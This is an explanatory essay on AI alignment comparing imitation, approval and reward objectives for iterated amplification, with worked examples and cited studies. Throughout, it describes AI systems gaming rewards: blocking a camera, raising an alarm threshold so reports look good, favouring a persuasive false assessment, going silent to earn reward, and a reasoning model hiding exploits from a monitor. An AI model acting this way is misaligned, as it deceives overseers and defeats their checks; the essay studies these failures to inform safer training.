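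An amplified overseer belongs in the third row. In iterated amplification, the engineer asks copies of the model what an action will lead to, which they may predict much better than the engineer can. If the question is "How good will tomorrow's report look?", a copy that has noticed that a higher threshold means fewer alarms can truthfully answer that it will look excellent. The engineer then approves of raising the threshold without knowing why the report will look good, and per-step training reinforces the action. It would be safer to ask the copies to explain how the action helps and to approve only if the explanation makes sense. But this brings back the problem of getting honest explanations from a model, and it gives up some of the good plans that the copies could have found.

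Heath, an independent researcher, has begun to test approval from learned raters in Camera Dropbox. He trained two classifiers on examples of the agent's behaviour, one to predict whether an action was part of the intended behaviour and the other whether it was part of the camera-blocking trick. He used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best version, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed to finish the task.

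Heath attributes this to too little training: his runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has had little chance to learn a harder trick, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the learned rater was safe. His second classifier also had to learn from examples of the trick, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the trick. The pilots don't show how far a learned rater can rely on outcomes before the model starts blocking the camera again.

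## Which objective gives the most capable system for its cost?

Developers who use MONA give up some capability for safety, and how much they can give up while staying competitive depends on what their rivals are doing. Hubinger distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A method has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system can do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. For example, an engineer with a thousand expert assistants might teach an excellent security model, but nobody would pay for the training. Training a model to copy a trainee would cost little, but the model wouldn't be very useful.

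In general, imitation takes fewer resources to pass on an ability that some overseer already has, but approval and reward are better at finding abilities that no overseer has demonstrated.

### How much the model learns from one example

In the locker problem with 64 lockers, an untrained model gives every locker the same probability. If the overseer names the right locker, the model gains log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information. If the overseer only marks the model's guess right or wrong, the verdict carries about 0.12 bits on average, roughly a fiftieth as much, because the guess is wrong 63 times in 64. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, and only when the model is right half the time.

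Longer answers widen the gap, because imitation provides a training signal for every word, while a rating provides only one for the whole answer. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), reinforcement learning provides a fixed number of bits per episode, regardless of its length. For example, a low score for answering "21" to a math problem doesn't indicate whether the model used the wrong order of operations or made an arithmetic mistake.

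Not all the extra information in a demonstration is useful. Much of it concerns wording, and an imitator can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without becoming as accurate. Critics also object that imitation treats trivial and important examples alike. Hubinger answers that developers can train on the most informative questions, or give important examples more weight, without changing what a perfect imitator does.

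Imitation also spares the model from having to find good answers by trial and error. Suppose a question has one correct answer, a*, which earns 1, while everything else earns 0. The expected update under approval or reward is then

π(a*) ∇log π(a*)

whereas imitating an overseer who always gives a* produces the update ∇log π(a*). If the model would give the correct answer one time in a billion, the first update is a billion times smaller than the second. In practice the model would never sample the answer at all.

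*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem for a reward based on the model's probability of reaching a reference answer. If that probability starts near zero, the model learns nothing. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability instead adds a term that works like supervised training on the reference answer, but then someone has to supply that answer, as in imitation.

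### Paying for the overseer

An ordinary reward function may be a few lines of code, but the overseer in iterated amplification is slower than the model by design. Dai asked Christiano why this wouldn't make the method uncompetitive. Christiano answered that an expensive overseer is fine if developers consult it rarely enough. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the model, it should compute the reward for fewer than one in ten of the model's actions.

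To see why, let each attempt by the model cost 1 unit and suppose the overseer rates a fraction f of the attempts. The average cost per attempt is

1 + 10f

which is 11 if the overseer rates everything, 2 if it rates one attempt in ten, and 1.1 if it rates one in a hundred. Below one in ten, the overseer adds less to the bill than the attempts themselves.

The model still has to learn from the attempts that nobody rates. For this, Christiano relies on *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, where the algorithm sees the true reward for only some attempts and uses hints that are easier to get for the rest. One reader worried that a few evaluations wouldn't contain enough information to determine the true reward. Christiano also said that even a tenfold slowdown might be small compared with the loss from giving up reinforcement learning.

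If the security engineer consults a hundred copies of the model for each rating, Christiano's rule allows fewer than one rating per hundred attempts. This ratio needn't grow from round to round, because after distillation each new overseer needs only one layer of assistants. The engineer's time may well cost more than the computation. Hubinger suggests letting the model answer in place of the human on a fixed fraction of questions, or more often when it is confident.

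Dai still couldn't see what reinforcement learning would add. He said developers usually choose it when nobody can demonstrate the task, when ratings are cheaper than demonstrations, or when they want to outperform the demonstrator. An amplified overseer can already demonstrate the task at the level developers want.

He also suspected that an overseer that needs a lot of computation would make the finished model less capable. A model trained on a simple reward function might learn that function accurately and search internally for actions that score well. A model with a tenth of its overseer's computation could learn only a rough version of the overseer, and it would check fewer candidate actions because each check would take more computation.

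Christiano wanted to use reinforcement learning to stay competitive, and Dai's list leaves two possible reasons for doing so. Because of the capacity gap, the model may be unable to use the overseer's demonstrations, however good they are. Ratings may also take less work to produce than demonstrations, or be easier to learn from.

### When a judge is easier to learn than a skill

Hubinger expects approval to give a richer signal than imitation if people find it easier to evaluate behaviour than to produce it. He adds that this advantage isn't certain, because a powerful language model could measure how far an answer is from the overseer's and provide a rich signal for imitation too.

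*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar choice in ordinary language-model training. Developers can fit the language model directly to people's preferences between pairs of answers, or they can train a reward model on those preferences and then use reinforcement learning. The second method can't add information about what people prefer, because the reward model learns from the same pairs and the language model's own samples contain nothing new about those preferences.

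Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, fitting a policy directly to preferences produces the same model as learning a reward from them and then training on it. Any policy defines a reward, which is the log-probability it gives to each answer. Reinforcement learning with a suitable bonus for varied output gives each answer a probability proportional to e to the power of its reward. Suppose the policy that best fits the preferences gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%. The matching rewards are log 0.7 and log 0.3, and training on them produces the same 70% and 30% probabilities. The proof assumes exact optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same preferences as the policy.

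In practice, the indirect route usually gives better results. Swamy and colleagues investigated why in controlled experiments on summarisation, using the same optimiser for both routes. They found evidence that several explanations were insufficient on their own, including the idea that reinforcement learning merely keeps the model closer to where it started. The best-supported explanation was a *generation–verification gap*. For some tasks, a simple rule is enough to check an answer, and that rule is easier to learn from preference data than the skill of answering. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that score well under that rule.

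If this is right, the advantage of approval depends on the task. Running a test to check a proposed repair could be far simpler than devising the repair, but checking an assessment of a whole network might take nearly as much skill as writing it, in which case approval training would gain little. Swamy and colleagues worked mostly with preferences between answers rather than an overseer's own answers, though they argue that similar reasoning applies to supervised training.

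The comparison should also include the research effort each objective needs. Hubinger argued that imitative amplification is just a language-modelling problem, so it would benefit from any general progress in language modelling. He thought language, including embedded images and videos, was rich enough for highly cognitive tasks, such as helping to design a better AI system, but probably not for fine motor control. He expected reinforcement learning in complicated environments to be expensive, because the model has to generate its own experience and learns slowly from it.

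That argument supports imitation less clearly than it did in 2020. The developers of leading language models now also put a lot of work into reinforcement learning, and approval and reward training benefit from that work, as Saunders anticipated.

### What the finished system could do

A perfect imitator can do whatever HCH can do, so its performance depends on whether people can split up every task that matters. Hubinger names flashes of insight as a possible exception, a problem Dai had already raised with Christiano. Someone may think about a problem for months before a solution suddenly occurs to them, and not know what mental shortcuts led to it. They can't pass those shortcuts on to assistants, but a reinforcement learning agent could develop its own by trial and error.

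Saunders suggested how amplification might keep up. Suppose the task is to find a string of 20 binary digits that passes some test. Trying strings one by one takes up to 2²⁰ checks, or about a million. An overseer can search this way when the strings are short, and distillation then teaches the model which strings are worth trying, so it finds answers much faster. The next overseer uses that model to search through longer strings.

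Dai objected that the overseer may be unable to use what the model has learned. The model might have learned that the answer's first digit nearly always follows from some feature of the question. But an overseer who splits a search over 21-digit strings into "strings that start with 0" and "strings that start with 1" has already fixed the first digit, so the pattern doesn't speed up either half.

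Saunders proposed asking the model how likely each half is to contain a solution and searching the more likely half first. This shortens the average search but not the longest one. Dai replied that the method works only for shortcuts whose form the designers know in advance. Saunders thought a small set of general questions like this might capture enough of the benefit to keep the search growing.

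An approval-trained model might produce ideas that no human would have come up with, which could make its tree more capable than HCH. It might also fill the tree with convincing but useless ideas. Hubinger notes that developers would notice the problem if these ideas failed quickly. If they took years to fail, developers could mistakenly consider approval the more capable method for a long time.

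Rewarding a whole episode can produce a more capable system than approval, because a strategy only has to work, and nobody has to see in advance why it would. This lets a program learn moves like AlphaGo's move 37. But the advantage disappears when episodes are too long to run. Christiano's example is an agent that has to plan over 40 years, which it can't learn to do from experience. The overseer then has to predict the long-term effects and include them in the reward, so the overseer's foresight limits the model, as in approval training.

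### Small models that copy large ones

Developers of reasoning models have compared imitation and reinforcement learning directly by training the same small model both ways. The best-known comparison is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems. It also trained the same base model to imitate the written reasoning of R1, its much larger reasoning model. The model trained by imitation scored higher on all five measures, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

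The French company Mistral found a smaller difference in the same direction with a 24-billion-parameter model, according to *Scale or Reason?* (2025). Imitation can also succeed with very little data. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on 920 solutions written by R1 to problems from past mathematics competitions. The resulting model consistently beat three models, including DAPO-32B, that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems.

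The advantage isn't universal. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that DAPO-32B slightly outperforms DeepSeek's own distilled model on three mathematics tests.

| Comparison | Average score, imitation | Average score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 32-billion-parameter model | 71.6 | 58.5 |
| Mistral, 24-billion-parameter model | 60.7 | 58.9 |
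| *Distillation Defenses*, 32-billion-parameter models | 91.4 | 93.6 |

Both models in the last row scored above 90% on all three tests, which left little room for a difference to show. The same study included another model trained with reinforcement learning that averaged only 85.1%, possibly because its training questions were too easy. So how well developers run reinforcement learning can matter more than which method they choose.

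These results don't show that imitation alone can create new abilities, because the teachers had usually learned theirs by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek then trained its small Qwen models on about 800,000 examples curated with R1. The small models were cheap to train because DeepSeek had already paid to train R1. *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

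In iterated amplification, the amplified overseer would take R1's place. The comparisons suggest that imitation is an efficient way to transfer a stronger system's abilities. Whether the system gets any stronger depends on the amplification step, which none of these experiments included.

### Scoring the student's own text

An ordinary imitator trains on text that its teacher wrote. When it makes a mistake that the teacher never would, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, so it makes more mistakes and drifts further from that data. Reinforcement learning avoids this by training the model on its own attempts, but it provides only one score for each attempt.

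On-policy distillation also trains on the model's own attempts, but it scores every token. It works as follows:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each token, given the text before it.
3. Each token's score is log π_teacher − log π_student, the difference between the two log-probabilities.
4. The algorithm makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.

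If the student gives a token a 60% chance and the teacher gives it 1%, the score is log(0.01/0.6), or about −4.1. If the student gives it 50% and the teacher gives it 90%, the score is about +0.6. On average, these updates reduce KL(student‖teacher), whereas ordinary imitation reduces KL(teacher‖student).

Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treats it as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalise the phrases where this mistake begins, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from what the student has already written.

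The Qwen team at Alibaba reported a large saving from this method. The three rows below describe the same small model, which first learned from a teacher's written answers and then continued with one of the two other methods. AIME'24 consists of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
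| Imitation of the teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab then tried a similar experiment with an 8-billion-parameter student. After copying solutions to 400,000 problems, the student scored 60% on AIME'24, and 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The company extrapolated that further copying would have needed about 2 million problems to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation was 9 times cheaper if the teacher's solutions already existed and about 30 times cheaper if the developer had to generate them. Much of the saving comes from using the teacher only to process the student's text, which takes a single pass. Neither figure includes the cost of training the teacher.

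On-policy distillation uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, but its objective is closer to imitation. The score depends on what the teacher would write, not what it would approve of, so a student that always gave the persuasive false assessment of the servers would score badly. Thinking Machines Lab calls the score "unhackable" for this reason. The company also found no benefit from counting later scores towards earlier tokens, so its version is myopic at the level of single tokens.

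Several developers, including those of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, have adopted the method, but it doesn't work with every teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the student and teacher need compatible patterns of thinking, and that the teacher must have capabilities beyond what the student saw in training, not just a higher test score. The student also needs some chance of producing the right kind of text, so developers usually begin with ordinary imitation.

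An amplified overseer might meet both conditions, since it consists largely of copies of the student and can solve harder problems than the student. However, a person can't state the probability of every word they might write next. A network trained to predict the person's part, like the one in the 2018 experiments, could supply probabilities for that part. But consulting the overseer's assistants again before scoring each token would eliminate most of the saving.

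### Can an imitator learn how to learn?

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines *continual learning* as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current language models lack this ability. Unless the developers have added some form of memory, what someone explains to a model in one conversation is not available to it in the next.

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that imitation can't teach a system to keep learning. In its example, a language-model-style network is trained to predict the moves of an Atari-playing program as the program improves from random play to expertise over a million updates. Developers then freeze the imitator's parameters and have it carry on. The original program improved by changing its parameters at every update. The imitator would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes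 with fixed parameters, which Byrnes considers practically impossible. The only realistic way to find out what a large learning algorithm will have learned after millions of steps is to run it, which is no longer imitation.

He applies the same reasoning to people. A model may be good at imitating Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a mathematical subject that appears in the training data. But it can't imitate the years-long process by which Joe would build a new field that isn't in the data.

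One reader objected that a model can build up new ideas without changing its parameters by writing notes to itself, which become part of the text it reads next. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on data with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicted that it couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books, because understanding one concept requires understanding several others first, and the model would have to work through them all afresh for each word it writes. He argued that its own notes would have the same limitation as the textbooks.

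The reader still thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write notes it could absorb quickly, and that AI research might not need such deep new concepts. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has done the linear algebra experiment.

In a separate exchange, the researcher Cole Wyeth defended the opposing view, having based a safety plan partly on the claim that pure imitation is probably safe. Byrnes told him that pure imitation imposes a "horrific capability tax", because a frozen imitator doesn't keep learning as people do. Adding another learning method would avoid this loss of capability, but the safety argument would no longer apply. For example, an agent trained to imitate Pac-Man players who spare the ghosts would soon stop sparing them if it went on learning from the score.

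Wyeth replied that he didn't want to add a second objective. He expects better imitation algorithms to copy people faithfully over longer periods, including the way people learn. He thinks the obstacles are similar to those in continual learning for language models, which developers have to overcome anyway.

Byrnes proposed a chess test in which a network is trained on the whole history of AlphaZero's improvement up to grandmaster level, an Elo rating of about 2500, and then has to extrapolate to 3500 without further updates. Wyeth agreed that this would fail with present methods, but thought a future imitation learner could do it. The learner would need a chess simulator and would have to play about as many games as AlphaZero did, but it wouldn't have to use AlphaZero's training procedure.

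That concession narrows the disagreement, since a system that has to play millions of games is practising as well as copying. Wyeth could be right in principle, and Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computation could learn to learn. But Wyeth doesn't describe an algorithm that would do this with a realistic amount of computation, so for now Byrnes has the stronger argument about systems that anyone could build.

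Iterated amplification avoids part of the problem because its model doesn't have to learn while it works. Each round copies the overseer as it is at that point, much like copying a snapshot of AlphaZero, which Byrnes agrees is easy, and the parameters then change between rounds. But the overseer still has to come up with the new ideas. If one person needs months of study to understand a new field, and each person in the tree works for only a day, the tree has to reach that understanding by dividing up the work. Byrnes thinks such understanding requires a single mind that changes as it learns.

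## Can the objectives be combined?

Christiano imagined that the distillation step would eventually use imitation and reinforcement learning together. Imitation starts the model near behaviour that people understand, and ratings can then correct it where copying goes wrong. How much of each benefit remains depends on how developers mix the signals.

### Imitation first, then approval with a penalty

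The usual recipe trains a model by imitation and then trains it to maximise approval, with a KL penalty for drifting from where it started. If π₀ is the imitation-trained model and β sets the price of drift, the objective is to maximise

Σ π(a) V(a) − β KL(π‖π₀)

The best policy is

π*(a) = π₀(a) e^(V(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) e^(V(a)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Writing out the divergence and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into

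−β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z

Training can't change the second term. The first is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as Bayes' rule, where the imitator gives the prior probability of each answer and the rating is evidence for or against it. They point out that without the penalty, maximising reward collapses the model onto a degenerate distribution.

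Suppose imitation has worked perfectly in the server example, so π₀ gives the sound, mediocre and false assessments with probabilities 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001. Their ratings are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.95.

| β | Sound | Mediocre | Persuasive but false | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.780 |
| 1 | 77.7% | 22.2% | 0.1% | 0.811 |
| 0.1 | 99.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.897 |
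| 0.02 | 98.3% | 0% | 1.7% | 0.901 |
| 0.005 | 3.1% | 0% | 96.9% | 0.948 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.950 |

At β = 0.1, the mixture is clearly better than either pure objective. It nearly eliminates the mediocre assessments, and the false one is still rare. But a developer couldn't tell from the ratings to stop there, because lowering β to 0.02 raises the average rating slightly, even though it makes the false assessment seven times as common.

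Lowering β has the same effect as training for longer without a penalty. After t rounds, the idealised training rule used earlier gives the same distribution as a penalty with β = 1/t. Stopping after 10 rounds is equivalent to β = 0.1. The false assessment took 131 rounds to catch up with the sound one, which corresponds to a β of about 0.0076.

The penalty can also allow good behaviour that the overseer never shows. Suppose that after imitation, the block-stacking robot fails in 999 trials out of 1,000 and stacks slowly in one. Slow stacking is rated 0.9 and failure 0, so with β = 0.1 the best policy stacks slowly 89% of the time. The robot improves this much because slow stacking is rated 0.9 higher than failure, whereas the false assessment had a lead of only 0.05. The penalty would allow an exploit with a lead of 0.9 just as easily. And if π₀ gave slow stacking a probability of exactly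 zero, the robot would never stack slowly, whatever the value of β.

### When the penalty fails

Some errors in the ratings make the KL penalty useless. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls slowly as their size grows. It proves that a model can then get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while its answers are no better than before. Suppose the starting model gives some worthless answer one time in a million, and the rater mistakenly scores it at a million. Raising that frequency to one in a thousand adds about 1,000 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006.

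If the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's real quality, relaxing the penalty improves real quality. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores consistent with light ones. They also ran an automated search for high-scoring text. If a model used the best text from that search 1% of the time, its divergence would be about 13 and its reward would rise by less than 0.03. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. A rating scale with a maximum rules out the extreme failure, but the false assessment still became dominant in the table above, where no rating was higher than 0.95.

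The penalty also measures distance from the imitator, which may differ from the overseer it learned from. Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator must assign some probability to simple behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, even if the person it learned from would never behave that way. Reinforcement learning can then exploit that probability. Switching to the simple behaviour adds some divergence at the start, but continuing it adds very little, because the imitator then assigns high probability to more of the same.

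They tested this with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Its total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation was limited to 10 in some runs and 20 in others. With the limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned the agent a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its permitted divergence on the first few silences. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the limit, the agent was silent at least as often.

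Even with a limit of 10, the agent often said nothing. A divergence of 10 corresponds roughly to behaviour that occurs once in e¹⁰, or 22,000, conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent had probably diverged further from real people than from Mixtral.

One proposal is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator would give it. Those probabilities may add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with whatever probability is left over. Nobody has a practical version yet. In iterated amplification, the imitator could ask the amplified overseer, but every request would add to the cost of training.

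### Choosing at random from the best answers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a related compromise called *quantilisation*. A quantiliser ranks the answers in a reference distribution by rating and picks one at random from the best-rated fraction q, weighted by their original probabilities. To approximate this with q = 0.1, a developer could sample 1,000 answers from the imitator and pick one at random from the 100 with the highest ratings.

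According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, choosing from the top 10% of answers has at most 10 times the expected harm of the reference distribution, and choosing from the top 1% has at most 100 times. This is because a quantiliser that chooses from the top fraction q makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the reference distribution. The guarantee assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. If rare benefits offset rare harms in the reference distribution, selection could keep the harms and lose the benefits.

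In the server example, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 gives the false assessment 1% of the time and the sound one 99% of the time. It would do the same if the false assessment were rated 950, because only the order of the ratings matters. This is its advantage over the KL penalty, which lets a large enough lead in rating overcome a starting probability, however low.

The cap also limits improvements. The same quantiliser would increase the share of trials in which the robot stacks slowly from 0.1% to only 1%. Setting q to 0.001 would make it stack slowly every time, but would also allow harm to increase a thousandfold.

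MIRI adds that quantilisers do badly in repeated games, which is a concern because iterated amplification repeats the distillation step. If the quantilised model helps to produce the next reference distribution, the tenfold bound applies again to a distribution that may already be ten times worse. After six rounds, the bound is a million times the expected harm of the original distribution. A stronger overseer might catch the errors before they build up, but the quantiliser's guarantee doesn't ensure this.

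### Training on both signals at once

Developers can also keep the imitation signal throughout training. Hubinger describes a joint objective that trains the model to imitate the overseer, rewards it for how well the overseer performs with its help, and penalizes it when the overseer judges it likely to cause a catastrophe. In the audit example, developers could hide intruders in a test network and reward the model whenever its answers help the engineer find one.

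To compare this with the KL penalty, replace the reward with the overseer's rating and leave out the catastrophe penalty. The objective is then Σ π(a) V(a) + λ Σ O(a) log π(a), where λ is the weight on imitation. At the optimum, each answer has probability

λ O(a) / (μ − V(a))

where μ is the number, larger than every rating, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Unlike in the KL formula, a good rating only divides by a smaller number, and the model keeps some probability on everything the overseer does. The table applies each method to both examples.

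| Training method | Gives the false assessment | Robot stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.2% | 89% |
| Joint objective, λ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.005 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Joint objective, λ = 0.005 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| Approval only | 100% | 100% |

The joint objective suits the robot because it can copy only the person's 5% failure rate, and a small weight on copying that can't outweigh a rating of 0.9. But if the weight on imitation is too small, the joint objective is almost as easy to exploit as approval alone.

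The weights can change during training. *Annealing* a part of the objective means gradually shrinking its weight to zero. If the reward is annealed, perfect training still leads to HCH, and the reward only speeds up learning. If imitation is annealed instead, perfect training leads to whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Hubinger would usually anneal the reward because HCH is easier to understand. He cautions that the reward helps only if doing well at the task is close to imitating HCH well.

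Annealing towards imitation also brings back the capacity gap. A robot that learned slow stacking from rewards would go back to failed attempts at copying once only the imitation signal remained. Developers would have to keep some of the reward signal to preserve what the robot learned from it. Hubinger instead proposes maximising reward while staying within a fixed distance of HCH. Whether this is safe depends on how developers measure the distance and whether a slightly altered HCH is still safe.

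The reward can also change how the model treats the engineer it advises. A model rewarded for her performance has to explain itself clearly, which could make it easier to oversee. But it also learns to change what she does, possibly by tricking her. Even a partial reward over many steps pushes the model away from myopia, so a check for myopia becomes harder to pass.

The catastrophe penalty has a similar trade-off. Occasional checks give a deceptive model time to learn to hide, whereas a constant penalty could steer the model away from deception before it starts deceiving. But the model may then learn to pass the check without becoming safe, much as OpenAI's reasoning model stopped mentioning its exploits when a monitor's output affected its reward.

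Another of Hubinger's proposals uses the task reward only to train a separate network. That network is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that learns the task, while a question-answering model learns to imitate Amp(M) and to tell the human enough to predict what the agent will do. Developers then discard the agent and deploy only the question-answerer. They would have to train two systems, and a capable agent could still do damage before they discard it. Christiano preferred to train such a pair together because he thought a question-answerer added afterwards would know less than the agent and so couldn't judge it well.

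### Combining amplification with debate

Hubinger worked out one combination in more detail in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020). The reward comes from a debate in which each debater is a human assisted by the model. Training on one question goes as follows:

1. Amp(M) gives an answer and an argument for it.
2. Amp(M) decides whether this is good enough. If it isn't, another copy of Amp(M) argues next, and can inspect how its opponent produced the previous argument.
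3. When the debate ends, Amp(M) judges whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered arguments were more helpful.
4. The model learns from who won, from a catastrophe penalty, and from the distance between its own answers and those of Amp(M).

If every debate ends after one argument, the combined method is just imitative amplification. Longer debates give the reward more influence. Hubinger liked this because debate would take over only on questions where the first answer wasn't good enough. One reader pointed out that a weak model might never produce an argument that satisfied the overseer, so the debate might never end.

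A more serious objection was that debate relies on two players who each try to win, but here the model only advises a person, who may not follow the advice. Suppose the model advises someone playing rock-paper-scissors who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. To get an even mix of moves, the model should recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. A perfect imitator of the person would instead produce each move a third of the time, so the two parts of the objective conflict.

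Hubinger accepted this but wasn't very worried, since he mostly wanted the process to end in amplification. He also expected the model and the amplified system to become nearly the same in the limit, which would remove the conflict. The second argument is weaker when there is a capacity gap, because then the two stay different no matter how long training lasts.

### Different signals for different questions

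Saunders, who would fall back on approval only where imitation would require a search, suggested choosing the signal question by question. In the network audit, a chain of questions might look like this:

- "Which repair should we make first?" The model learns to give the answer that the overseer rates highest.
- "How good is this repair?" The model imitates an overseer who works this out from facts about the repair.
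- "What is the most useful fact about this repair's consequences?" The model again learns from ratings, this time of how useful each fact is.

This lets the system find better facts, and better ways of dividing up problems, than the original demonstrators would have. Saunders worried that a long series of such improvements could make the system behave very differently from those demonstrators.

An imitated answer is only as safe as the sub-answers the overseer used to produce it. If the model finds a misleading "fact" that gets a high rating, an overseer who relies on it will misjudge the larger question, and imitation will then teach the model that misjudgement. A single exploitable sub-question can therefore affect every answer that depends on it. Approval is probably safest for sub-questions whose answers the overseer can check independently, such as whether a password opens a test account,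 and riskiest for those where the overseer has to be persuaded.

### What developers do now

Developers of language models already combine the signals, mostly in sequence. In *pretraining*, a model learns to imitate the writers of a huge body of text by predicting what they wrote. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it imitates examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning then trains it to score higher with human raters, reward models trained on their preferences, other language models, or programs that check the answer.

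*Constitutional AI*, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, replaced part of the human feedback with the model's own. The model wrote an answer, criticised it according to a written principle and revised it. It then learned to imitate the revised answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

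More recent recipes alternate between the signals. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a base model to imitate a few thousand worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It generated many more solutions with the resulting model, kept the good ones, and trained the base model to imitate them, along with examples of other tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning used programs to check answers where possible and reward models elsewhere. The Qwen3 report (2025) lists three kinds of grader in the final stage of training: fixed rules, a model that compares answers with a reference, and a reward model trained on preferences. Some developers also use on-policy distillation.

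The KL penalty has become less standard. The developers of DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, removed it in 2025 because they expected a model that learns long reasoning to move far from its starting point. A program that checks a final answer may be hard enough to fool that removing the penalty does little harm, but removing it would be riskier with a human or a language model as the grader. Developers also don't always know exactly what their graders reward. OpenAI, for example, accidentally graded chains of thought.

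Parts of these recipes resemble amplification. Writing, criticising and revising an answer takes longer than writing it once but produces a better answer, and Constitutional AI distils this process into a single step. DeepSeek did something similar by sampling many solutions and imitating the good ones. But Constitutional AI uses written principles where amplification uses a person to split up the question, and DeepSeek relied heavily on tasks with known answers to tell which solutions were good.

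The 2021 book-summarising project came closer to approval-based amplification, because its labellers judged the model's work with the model's help. To turn a current training method into approval-based amplification, a developer would have to replace the grader with a person who consults copies of the model being trained, and update those copies as the model improves.
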